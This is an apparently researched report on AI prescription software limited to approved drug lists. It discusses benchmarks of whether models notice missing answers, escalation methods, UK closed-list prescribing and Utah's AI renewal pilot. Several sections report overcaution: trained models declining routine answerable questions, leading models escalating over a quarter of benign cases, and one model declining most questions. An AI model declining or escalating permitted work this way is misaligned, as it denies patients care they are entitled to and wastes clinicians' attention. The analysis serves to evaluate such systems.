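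In 2025, Maxime Griot and colleagues took a broader approach with MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions. Some are missing the correct answer and others cannot be answered at all, and the model can choose options that indicate this. Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lacked the awareness of their own limits that reliable medical reasoning requires. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes MetaMedQA among 30 medical tests to measure whether models recognize unanswerable questions.

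### How newer models do

By April 2026, the leading models were scoring about 96% on ordinary MedQA questions, according to Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* (2026). Scores remain much lower when the correct answer is missing from the options.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the replacement test on 1,259 MedQA questions and 1,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 72.4% on MedQA and from 82.5% to 45.0% on the Indian questions. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini at a low reasoning setting to save money, which may have hurt its scores. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 41.7% on MedQA, close to its result in the much smaller 2025 experiment.

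*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran MetaMedQA with two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 recognized 67.8% of the questions whose right answer was missing and 56.2% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller and older model, recognized 19.1% and 25.9%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so AI could score higher today.

In the earlier invented example of a service with 1,000 patients, a closed list matched the open system's 560 units of harm if the software caught about 63 of 100 out-of-list cases. At GPT-5.5's detection rate, the software would catch 68 of them, and total harm would be 506 units. At GPT-4.1 nano's rate, it would catch 19, and the total would be 1,045. Both totals assume that the software never escalates a patient whom the list covers.

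Models do worse on harder cases. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of questions, including one about what the doctor should do next in real cases from the journal JAMA. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer to the JAMA questions, GPT-4o chose it about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%.

### Why a forced choice produces a plausible wrong answer

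Suppose a model scores every acne drug for Ellen, whose acne flares each month. It gives spironolactone a 70% chance of being the best treatment, tretinoin 24%, clindamycin 4% and azelaic acid 2%. If code then removes spironolactone because it isn't on the approved list, it has to divide the other three probabilities by 0.30 to make them add up to 100%. This raises tretinoin to 80%, clindamycin to 13% and azelaic acid to 7%. Tretinoin now appears fairly likely to be the best treatment, although the model originally gave it only a 24% chance.

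An escalation option would solve this problem if the model gave it all the probability that belongs to unlisted drugs, making escalation the most likely choice at 70%. Models often don't do this.

One likely reason is that exam questions almost always include the right answer, so a model can score well by finding the most likely option without checking whether it is right. Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and gave three models only the answer options. The models typically chose correctly 40–50% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5-mini correctly chose reassurance for the question about the boy's foot, after inferring from the brace and operations among the options that the hidden question probably concerned a foot deformity.

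Guo and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings that reward helpfulness may teach models to answer even when they should decline, but they did not test this explanation.

More wrong options make the problem worse. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of wrong answers from one to three, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing "None of the above" fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on ordinary questions. If AI prescribers behave the same way, a longer approved list will include the best treatment for more patients, but the software will be worse at noticing when a patient's best treatment is missing.

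Cocchieri and colleagues also asked the questions without any options, and their MedQA results suggest a better design:

| Model | Right answer listed | Right answer removed | No options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 58.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 41.7% | 83.1% |

All four models were much better at naming the right answer than at noticing that it was missing. A developer could therefore ask the model to name the best treatment before showing it the approved list, then use ordinary code to check whether the treatment is on the list. For Ellen, the model would write "spironolactone", and the code would escalate her case because that drug isn't on the list.

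Under this design, the code would escalate a patient unnecessarily if the model named an unlisted drug when the patient would do just as well on a listed one. The exam scores are only indirect evidence for the design, partly because AI models helped grade the answers given without options.

### How the wording of the escalation option matters

Guo and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". All three avoid a wrong treatment, but the models did not use them equally. On the JAMA questions, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance", the option most like escalation, 20%.

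Offering "I don't know" alongside "None of the above" didn't help much either. The 17 models chose "I don't know" in only 5–9% of cases on average, depending on the set of questions, and chose a wrong answer in 52–71%. When GPT-5.2 answered the JAMA questions without writing out its reasoning, adding "I don't know" slightly increased its share of wrong answers.

Based on these results, a developer could ask the model whether any listed treatment fits the patient, and have code refer the patient to a physician if the answer is "no". This might work better than asking the model whether it needs help. But rewording the question would not be enough for a model that detects a missing answer only half the time.

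### Confidence thresholds

The simplest remedy is to escalate whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Developers can calculate confidence from the probabilities the model gives each option or prompt the model to rate it. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on 2,000 medical questions each.

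Suppose a service tests its software on 1,000 patients and obtains these invented results:

| Confidence | Patients | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 5 |
| 85% to under 95% | 250 | 15 |
| 70% to under 85% | 150 | 24 |
| Under 70% | 100 | 40 |

With no threshold, the software decides all 1,000 cases and makes 84 errors. A 70% threshold escalates 100 patients and leaves 44 errors among the other 900. An 85% threshold escalates 250 patients and leaves 20 errors, and a 95% threshold escalates 500 and leaves five.

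The best threshold depends on how the harm of a wrong choice compares with the harm of an escalation. Using the harms from the invented service, 12 units and 1 unit, escalation is again better when the probability of a wrong choice is above about 8%. Patients in the 70–85% band should therefore go to a clinician, since 16% of the choices for them are wrong. Only 6% are wrong in the 85–95% band, so those patients should not be escalated. Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% would escalate 250 more patients to prevent 15 errors, adding 250 units of harm to avoid 180.

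This method assumes that confidence falls when errors become more likely, and that future patients resemble those in the test. The first assumption partly holds for GPT-5.5. In the MetaMedQA rerun, it was right 84.9% of the time and its average confidence was 91.2%. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 nano, which is not much better than chance. But GPT-5.5's average confidence was still high when it was wrong, so many of its errors would pass a moderate threshold.

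Both assumptions can fail for unusual patients. Ellen's case would pass a threshold of 75% because removing spironolactone raised the system's confidence in tretinoin to 80%. A kind of patient who appears once in 1,000 test cases also has little effect on where the threshold is set. Such cases can be much harder for models. Those that Warner and colleagues tested averaged 78% on MedQA but 37% on M-ARC, a set of 100 questions about rare situations in which familiar reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

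### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single choice, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. The designer first needs *n* earlier patients whose right treatment is known. For each of them, the designer calculates a score:

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right treatment)

A high score means the model gave the right treatment a low probability. For an accepted failure rate of *α*, the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the cut-off *q* to the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number. For a new patient, the set contains every treatment for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most *q*.

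With nine earlier patients, suppose the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. For a success rate of 80%, the cut-off is at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is 0.60. The set will contain every treatment to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. The software could then prescribe if the set contains exactly one drug and escalate otherwise:

| New patient | Tretinoin | Clindamycin | Azelaic acid | Set | Action |
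|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Tretinoin | Prescribe |
| Carla | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 | Tretinoin, clindamycin | Escalate |
| Dev | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Empty | Escalate |
| Ellen | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 | Tretinoin | Prescribe |

If a new patient comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the right treatment. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will produce large sets that are little use to a prescriber.

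The argument holds only if the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that any order of the ten patients would have been equally likely. The right treatment must also be among the options, so the argument does not hold for Ellen, whose treatment is not listed. If a tenth of patients need an unlisted drug, sets of listed drugs can contain the right one for at most 90% of patients.

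A designer could add escalation as an option and include out-of-list patients, for whom escalation is the right answer, among the earlier cases. But the guarantee is an average over all patients. If a tenth of patients are out-of-list, the system could get all of them wrong and still meet a 90% guarantee by getting everyone else right. Setting a separate cut-off for out-of-list patients would prevent this, but the designer would first have to collect enough of their cases, and the guarantee would not extend to new kinds of cases.

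Tests on small models show that the method can be weak in practice. *Knowing When to Abstain*, a 2026 study of medical models under uncertainty, tested Llama 3.1 8B. In one setup, the model answered about 57% of questions correctly, and its sets contained 3.3 options on average. Altering the questions reduced accuracy to 45% but increased the average set size only to 3.7. Stronger models should produce smaller sets.

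### Training a system to defer

A confidence threshold ignores how well the clinician would do. Learning to defer takes this into account by training the system on cases that record both the right treatment and a clinician's decision. For a patient *x*, the system should defer when:

*P*(clinician is right | *x*) − *P*(software is right | *x*) > *c*

Here *c* is the penalty for using the clinician, on the same scale. Suppose it is 0.05. If the software has a 60% chance of being right and the clinician has an 85% chance, the system defers to the clinician. If both have a 60% chance, the system keeps the case, because deferring would add the penalty without improving the decision. A rule that escalated every case in which the software's chance of being right was below 85% would escalate both patients.

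This method assumes that the training data include enough patients of each kind, and that clinicians will do as well on deferred cases as they did in the data. Both assumptions are doubtful for unusual patients. There may be too few of them to estimate either probability, and a generalist who receives the case may know less about it than the specialists whose decisions were recorded. Clinicians may also do worse if the system sends them more cases than they can handle. If the training data come from clinicians who were restricted to the approved list, the data will contain no examples in which an unlisted drug was the right answer.

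Some developers train models to decline questions without estimating how well a clinician would answer them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing. In a medical example, other models assumed details that the question didn't give and chose a diagnosis, while the trained model refused and identified the missing information. Such an explanation could save time for the clinician who receives the case.

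Such training can also teach a model to decline too often. One example in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) asks about the vaccine vial label that changes color with heat. The correct answer was among the options, but the trained model chose "I Don't Know" and said the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a correct refusal, although a prescriber that behaved this way would send a routine case to a clinician.

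### Missed and unnecessary escalations

A good test has to let the model decline both when the right answer is present and when it is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models this way on 194 questions about Arctic science. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one made the models decline only 5 percentage points more often on average.

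| Model | Declined, right answer present | Declined, right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT Astra declined most often when the answer was missing, but mainly because it declined most often overall. If a prescriber declined at the same rates with 1,000 patients, 100 of them out-of-list cases, it would correctly escalate 74 of those cases but also escalate 567 patients it could have treated. Its completion rate would be about 36%.

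These rates probably don't carry over to common medical conditions. The questions concern findings from individual research papers, which the models often did not know, so declining was often sensible. No expert checked the questions. But the experiment shows why a high rate of declining doesn't prove that a model notices missing answers.

The best recent medical evidence on escalation comes from Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), which tested 20 models on 900 invented patients. Each model read a summary of each patient's symptoms and history and could flag a dangerous condition. Routine care was enough for 260 patients, while the other 640 needed more, such as a scan or a same-day referral.

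| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The best models of 2026 rarely miss a serious case in this test, but they escalate more than a quarter of the benign ones. GPT-5.2 missed about as few serious cases as Claude Opus 5.5 but escalated many more benign ones, so newer models seem to have become less overcautious without becoming less safe.

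The benchmark weights a miss seven times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation, and gives serious and benign cases equal weight. Most patients of an online prescribing service would be benign cases, which changes the comparison. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients need escalation. At the rates above, Claude Opus 5.5 would miss fewer than one of them and escalate 271 patients unnecessarily. Claude Haiku 4.5 would miss three and escalate 166 unnecessarily. Claude Opus 5.5 would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 40 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation. That ratio is reasonable for a possible heart attack but not for mild acne, where a miss usually means some extra weeks of spots.

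Unnecessary escalations also take up clinicians' attention. In this example, more than nine in ten of the patients Claude Opus 5.5 sent to a clinician would not have needed one, and a clinician who sees mostly false alarms may start to review cases less carefully.

Cortico, which builds clinical software, discloses that AI models wrote the reference judgments used to validate the benchmark's scoring rules, and that two of those models are also in the ranking. It also discloses that the benchmark excludes cases in which the right decision is unclear from the summary. In an audit, reviewers judged 27.0% of the models' answers to such cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases that remained. The miss rates in the table are therefore probably too low for the patients who are hardest to judge. The benchmark also measures whether models recognize danger, but a patient like Ellen, whose right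 answer is not on the list, may not be in danger.

### What exam questions leave out

Each patient summary in MedSafe-Dx ends with the statement "Symptoms and history not listed were asked about and are absent." A real patient's history may be incomplete or wrong, because patients forget to mention drugs, misunderstand questions or give the answer they think will get them a prescription. Even a model with a perfect test score would miss Ellen's case if her history left out the monthly flares.

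The share of out-of-list patients a system catches is therefore at most the share whose history reveals the problem times the share of those the model recognizes. If the history reveals the problem for 80% of these patients and the model recognizes 67.8% of those, the system catches at most 54%, which is below the 63% the invented service needed to break even.

Exam questions also include the relevant facts, while an automated prescriber has to decide what to ask. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports on a test of 21 models, which found that their reasoning was still limited at the initial diagnosis, when doctors have the least information. Researchers could test this skill with actors playing patients who leave out or misstate important details unless the software asks good questions.

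Missing-answer tests may also exaggerate some dangers. Exam writers choose alternatives that are clearly wrong, but an approved list that lacks the best drug for a patient may include another that helps almost as much. A prescriber that doesn't notice the omission may therefore do little harm.

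## What happened when nurses and pharmacists prescribed from closed lists

Exam questions give only indirect evidence of how a prescriber with a closed list would treat real patients. The United Kingdom has a record of real patients going back to 1994, when some nurses began prescribing from an approved list. The government dropped the main list in 2006 but kept other closed arrangements, and one of them now handles more than two million consultations a year.

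### From a short list to almost any drug

The first list was for district nurses and health visitors, who care for people in the community. The Scottish Government's *Non medical prescribing in Scotland* dates it to an English pilot in 1994. Community nurses still have a similar short list, which includes skin creams, laxatives, mild painkillers, nicotine replacement and wound dressings, according to *Trends over time in prescribing by English primary care nurses*.

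From 2002, nurses with extra training could prescribe from an extended formulary for minor ailments, minor injuries, health promotion and palliative care. By 2005 it covered about 240 medicines for 110 conditions, according to James's editorial for diabetes nurses, *The future of non-medical prescribing is here and now*. Nurses could prescribe a listed drug only for its listed conditions. James gives the example of aspirin, which they could prescribe at 300 mg for a headache but not at 75 mg to protect the heart. Daily aspirin carries a greater risk of bleeding than a single dose, which is a reason to treat the two uses differently. But most diabetes drugs were not on the list, so even nurses who specialized in diabetes could not prescribe them from it.

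Latter, Maben and colleagues assessed the scheme for the government in *An Evaluation of Extended Formulary Independent Nurse Prescribing* (2005). They surveyed 246 nurse prescribers, observed consultations at ten sites and asked medical experts to rate a sample. The experts considered the prescribing generally appropriate but had a few concerns about how nurses took histories and made diagnoses.

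The vast majority of the nurses said the list limited their practice in unhelpful ways. They most often wanted more antibiotics, followed by drugs for asthma and other breathing problems. Nearly a fifth prescribed fewer than five items a week, and the reason they gave most often was the list. Many nurses also got drugs in other ways, such as asking a doctor to sign a prescription. Part of the harm from leaving drugs off the list was therefore delay and extra work for doctors, which ratings of prescribing quality do not measure.

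The list was also slow to change. The Scottish Government reports that proposed changes took 12 to 17 months to put into effect. After a public consultation in 2005, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines recommended letting qualified nurses prescribe any licensed medicine for any condition within their competence. The rules changed in May 2006, although limits on controlled drugs remained.

Latter, Blenkinsopp and colleagues then examined prescribing without the list, in *Evaluation of nurse and pharmacist independent prescribing* (2010). They concluded that it was safe and clinically appropriate, but again found room for improvement in assessment and diagnosis. Their evidence included recordings of 100 consultations, which raters scored on ten questions, such as whether the drug suited the condition. *Implementation of independent nurse prescribing in UK mental health settings* reports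 that on nine of the ten, raters judged between 79% and 93.5% of the prescribing appropriate. The lowest score, 69.5%, was for choosing the cheapest of several equally good drugs.

These evaluations found no sign that removing the list made prescribing dangerous. But they used different methods, neither compared similar nurses with and without a list, and 100 consultations are too few to reveal a rare harm. *Collaborative Primary-Care Workforce Models* cites a larger review of 46 studies in which nurse and pharmacist prescribers achieved results similar to doctors' on blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, but not all of those studies reported adverse events.

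Nurses also did not start prescribing everything. James expected diabetes nurses to use a small range of drugs they knew well, such as insulin and statins. The law now limited nurses to drugs they were competent to prescribe, and left each nurse to judge which drugs those were. An AI prescriber without an approved list would have to make the same judgment, and AI models still often fail to detect when the right answer is missing.

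### Directions that stayed closed

A patient group direction is a written authority that lets staff such as nurses, paramedics and pharmacists supply a named drug to a defined group of patients without a prescription. *Patient group directions*, official guidance last updated in 2017, lists what a direction must contain besides the drug's name, including the condition, the excluded patients, the dose, the quantity, the length of treatment and when to refer a patient to a doctor. A pharmacist and either a doctor or a dentist must sign the direction.

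The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Introduction to PGDs* says that patients must fit a direction's inclusion criteria exactly, and that staff cannot use clinical judgment to supply a drug outside them. Staff must refer patients who do not meet the criteria.

Directions have probably lasted because their use is narrow. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, recommends reserving them for limited situations and treating most patients individually. It advises against using them when the diagnosis is uncertain, for long-term conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, or for drugs that need frequent dose changes or complex monitoring. A direction also expires after at most three years, so somebody has to review it.

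Some of the automated systems described earlier would fall outside these limits. Doctronic renews blood pressure drugs, and Stanford's voice assistant adjusted insulin, which NICE gives as an example of a drug to leave out of a direction. In both systems, a clinician has already prescribed the drug to that particular patient, a safeguard that directions lack. But given the NICE advice, success with directions may be weak evidence for automated care of long-term conditions.

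### How many cases staff could settle alone

Stevens, Mansel and Cutter (2024), in *Comparing independent prescribing to patient group direction use*, measured what directions allow staff to do. They examined records from a Welsh service that provides general practice care at night and on weekends. Three paramedics worked there under 19 directions, alongside three nurses who could prescribe almost anything. The nurses prescribed 452 of 455 medicines without help. The paramedics supplied 129 medicines, as follows:

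| How the paramedic supplied the medicine | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, under a direction | 36 | 28% |
| With a prescriber's help, because no direction covered the drug | 30 | 23% |
| With help, because the direction excluded the patient | 25 | 19% |
| With help, although a direction applied | 22 | 17% |
| Records unclear | 16 | 12% |

The directions covered the drug in 77% of cases, but paramedics handled only 28% on their own. They would have handled 45% if they had used a direction every time one clearly applied, and 57% even if all the unclear cases had also qualified. The share of prescriptions that involve a listed drug can therefore greatly overstate the completion rate, because many patients who need the drug don't meet the conditions for using it.

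The 22 unnecessary requests for help resemble those of an AI that escalates too readily. Some may have reflected good judgment. Stevens and colleagues suggest that a paramedic might have asked for help after recognizing that a drug not covered by a direction would be better. If each request took five minutes of a doctor's time, the 88 requests would have cost £1,672.

The study was small and counted only medicines that patients received, so it could not identify patients who went home without an unlisted drug they needed because the paramedic never thought of it.

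*A comparison between independent nurse prescribing and patient group directions* (Black, Gage and colleagues, 2020) reviewed notes from 1,682 consultations at five sexual health services. Nurse prescribers made 9% of the errors they could have made, and nurses working under directions made 8%. Most of the errors were omissions from the notes, and the researchers judged medication decisions safe in 98% of all consultations. The closed list made little difference to quality here, although nurses may have used directions for simpler cases.

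The nurses using directions also went outside them in 39 consultations, or about 8% of those in which they provided medication, even though the rules allow no exceptions. They were able to break a direction, as an AI model can break an instruction in its prompt. A limit in code would have stopped all 39, including any in which the nurse was right to make an exception.

### England's scheme for seven conditions

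Pharmacy First is the largest of these closed arrangements. Since January 2024, it has let pharmacists in England supply prescription drugs, mainly under patient group directions, for earache, sore throat, sinusitis, shingles, impetigo, infected insect bites and uncomplicated urinary tract infections in women.

Suppose a woman goes to her pharmacy with a bladder infection. The scheme offers one antibiotic for this, nitrofurantoin, which is unsuitable for people whose kidneys work poorly. If hers do, the pharmacist has to refer her, even when they know which other antibiotic would suit her. Her case falls outside the list, and a pharmacist who knows about her kidneys will recognize that.

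That knowledge may be hard to obtain. *Understanding the Factors Involved in the Development and Early Implementation* describes a rapid launch in which pharmacists had too little time for training and their computer systems made patient records hard to share.

About 94% of patients needed no onward referral, according to a pharmacy trade body's analysis reported in Pharmacy Business' *CCA calls for Pharmacy First expansion to boost antibiotic stewardship*. This is far above the Welsh paramedics' 28%, but the two figures measure different things. Pharmacy First patients have one of seven fairly simple conditions, and a consultation that ends with advice and no drug can count as complete. The 94% may also leave out people whom pharmacies turned away before a formal consultation began. Referrals have been common enough to annoy family doctors, and Pulse, a magazine for them, reports criticism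 of pharmacies that send patients back to general practice.

The government has responded by relying less on closed directions. Since October 29, 2026, approved pharmacists who are qualified to prescribe have been able to do so within the scheme, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First service*. The health department expects this to reduce referrals back to doctors. It also reserved the scheme's new conditions for these pharmacists. One of these conditions is mild to moderate acne in young people, according to Community Pharmacy England's *NHS England announce the new Pharmacy First prescribing pathways*. England and Utah both widened access to acne treatment in the same month, but England required a qualified human prescriber, while Utah allowed software to choose from a list.

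### Antibiotics under the scheme

A closed list can make a drug easier to obtain as well as harder. Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First* reports more than 2.3 million consultations for the seven conditions between April 2024 and March 2025. The share that ended without an antimicrobial drug ranged from 15% to 55%, presumably depending on the condition. Pye (2026) reports in *Medicines issued through Pharmacy First consultations increase by a third* that the number of items supplied rose by 32% in a year, to nearly 2.5 million in 2025/26.

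The trade body's analysis found that 88% of the antibiotics pharmacists supplied were the recommended first-line treatment. It excluded bladder infections because pharmacists had no choice of drug for them. The figure measures whether pharmacists picked the right drug from the list, not whether the patient needed an antibiotic.

There is some reason for concern about unnecessary antibiotic treatment. LSHTM's *Pharmacy First Evaluation*, the website of the scheme's independent evaluators, reports that pharmacies in England may be twice as likely as those in Wales to supply antibiotics for a sore throat, based on data from the English service's first six months. Differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. So could the Welsh service's use of a rapid test for the bacteria that cause strep throat, since English pharmacists rely on a score based on symptoms. If the difference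 in testing does explain part of the gap, better information about each patient would reduce unnecessary treatment more than a change to the list of drugs would.

Chemist+Druggist's *Pharmacy First* reports that national surveillance found no change in resistance to nitrofurantoin after the scheme began. This finding is reassuring but early, and Pharmacy First accounted for only 4% of antibiotic use in primary care. LSHTM is leading a three-year evaluation that will compare hospital admissions and complications of delayed treatment among the scheme's patients with those among patients receiving ordinary care from doctors. Those results will be better evidence of safety than any figure on how closely pharmacists followed the list.

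### Restricting what hospital doctors can prescribe

Hospitals have long restricted doctors' use of certain antibiotics, for example by requiring an infection specialist's permission. The Cochrane review *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients* (Davey, Marwick and colleagues, 2017) covered 221 studies of hospital antibiotic policies, including 58 randomized trials. The policies included both restrictions and measures to help doctors choose well, such as advice and feedback on their prescribing.

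The policies raised the share of patients treated as the hospital intended from 43% to 58% in the trials that measured this. They also shortened antibiotic treatment by about two days. About 11% of patients died both with and without the policies, so using fewer antibiotics did not appear to increase deaths.

Restriction and support each improved prescribing, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with support. In an earlier version of the review, from 2013, restriction had a larger effect than persuasion after one month, but there was no clear difference after a year. Restriction may therefore be most useful when a hospital needs prescribing to change quickly.

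Several studies in the 2017 review raised the concern that restrictions delay treatment and damage trust between specialists and other doctors, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty. Delay is still a serious concern, because a patient with sepsis may need a restricted antibiotic within an hour. An automated prescriber that escalates a case can cause the same delay if no clinician is available to respond. Hospital doctors can at least ask for the drug they want by name, but software cannot do so if it has not recognized that the case falls outside its list.

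### Renewals under a written plan

The closest British equivalent of an automated renewal is supplementary prescribing, which began in 2003. A doctor diagnoses the patient and agrees on a written plan with the patient and a nurse or pharmacist, who can then prescribe the drugs in it. Each patient therefore has their own approved list. The Scottish Government considered this suitable for long-term conditions such as asthma and diabetes, the kind of illness for which NICE advises against group directions.

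Individual plans prevent many of the problems caused by leaving drugs off a list, because the doctor can include whatever that patient is likely to need. But someone has to write each plan, and James describes nurses' early difficulties with the process, including getting access to a doctor in rural areas. Plans also could not help patients who arrived with a new problem and needed treatment immediately.

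Many American clinics use a cheaper method, in which nurses, pharmacists or software renew prescriptions under one written protocol for all patients. An entry for lisinopril might require a visit in the past year and recent tests of potassium and kidney function, with all other requests going to the prescriber. If a protocol settles 80% of requests and the clinic adds a required test that 30% of those patients have not had, the protocol will settle only 56%. The extra referrals are worthwhile if the test often reveals a problem, but they mostly cause delay if it rarely does.

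### How far the comparison with software holds

The British record is good evidence that a closed list can work for narrow, well-defined conditions, and that prescribers start looking for ways around it when they treat a wider range of patients. Both conclusions probably apply to software too, because they depend more on patients' needs than on who is prescribing.

The record is weaker evidence that software would handle out-of-list cases safely. In the Welsh service, paramedics asked 30 times for a drug that no direction covered. They could do this because their training went well beyond the 19 directions and because a person in the room with a patient can notice things that aren't on any form. A list-limited AI may have similar medical knowledge, but it has to use that knowledge to decide that nothing on its list is suitable, and it receives only what the patient types or photographs.

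Clinicians also differ in what they notice, so one may catch an error that another misses. Suppose a list omits an important exclusion, and each clinician who sees an affected patient has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting the omission. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody has reported it after ten such patients is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Software that misses the problem in the first patient will probably miss it in the next nine, and it may treat them all in a single afternoon.

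Consistency is an advantage when the rules are right. The nurses observed in Latter and colleagues' 2005 study asked about current prescription drugs in only about three-quarters of consultations, and about allergies less often. Software can require every patient to answer both questions before it continues. It can also apply exclusions the same way at busy and quiet times.

Software can also keep much better records. Most of the errors that Black and colleagues found were omissions from the notes. An automated system can store the patient's answers, the version of the list and the reason for each decision. These records make a mistake that affects many patients easier to repair, but only after someone notices it. If physicians discover a missing exclusion, for example, the company can search for every patient it affected and contact them.

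British nurses waited 12 to 17 months for changes to their list because of the approval process. A state that approves each change to an AI's list could easily create the same delay, even though engineers can make the change in minutes.

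## Field data from AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic goes further than the written renewal protocols in many American clinics, because the software also interviews the patient and, in the later stages, can renew a prescription before any physician reviews it. The parties signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and the service opened in January 2026. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

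### What the agreement permits

The AI may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The approved list is Schedule C of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement and has 192 lines in nine drug classes. Most are long-term drugs, such as amlodipine for hypertension, but some are available without a prescription, such as melatonin and vitamin E.

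Schedule C does not give the form of each drug, so a physician reviewing the list can't tell exactly what some entries permit. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company took all injectables off the list. But the list includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, which US doctors give by injection. It also includes the painkiller ketorolac. A 30-day renewal of ketorolac tablets would be unsafe because the US label limits them to five days, but doctors sometimes prescribe ketorolac eye drops for longer. The software may well handle both drugs properly.

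Before the AI asks about a prescription, patients have to acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI and that they can complain to the state. They also have to acknowledge how Doctronic will use their data. The checks of identity, pill bottle and prescription records come next, followed by the eight-part medical history. If the AI approves the renewal, the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI.

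The AI must escalate if it finds conflicting information or a newer prescription, if the patient may be having complications from the drug, or if the case is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not state them, so readers can't check how readily the AI is supposed to escalate, though they can check whether a drug is on Schedule C.

Physician review loosens in three phases:

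| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report how often the AI approves renewals and how often physicians agree with it. In the later phases, Doctronic must also report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures, although the state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

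### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Accounts differ on the size of Phase One. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives a total of 250 patients, as the agreement does, and Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* gives 250 cases. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic described a similar rule in November. With nine classes, that would mean 2,250 decisions.

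The difference matters most for riskier drugs such as blood thinners, which make up only five of the 192 lines. If patients requested every listed drug equally often, the first 250 requests would include about six for blood thinners, far too few to show whether the AI renews them safely. Under the per-class rule, physicians would check 250 blood thinner requests.

The agreement is the only official text that gives a number, so its total of 250 patients applies unless the state has amended it in writing. But reaching that total does not automatically end the review, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) made Phase Two conditional on consistent safety in Phase One. The pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it opened, according to Fierce Healthcare. By the end of September, it had received 2,317 requests, almost certainly from more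 than 250 people. In practice, the state's judgment about safety now determines when Phase One ends.

Accounts of Phase Two also conflict. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of cases, which would be about 100 patients.

### How 91% became 97%

In early results the state published in May 2026, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small.

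The first physician approved 91 of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended. For the other nine, the physician asked for more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. A second physician reviewed those nine and considered renewal appropriate in about six. The 97% figure is therefore the share of recommendations that at least one of the two physicians approved.

This method can only raise the agreement rate, because second physicians reviewed only the cases that first physicians had questioned. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86 of the original 100. The 91% figure is the better one to compare with studies that used a single reviewer.

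Automation bias probably inflates even the 91% figure. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have missed anything the patient forgot to mention.

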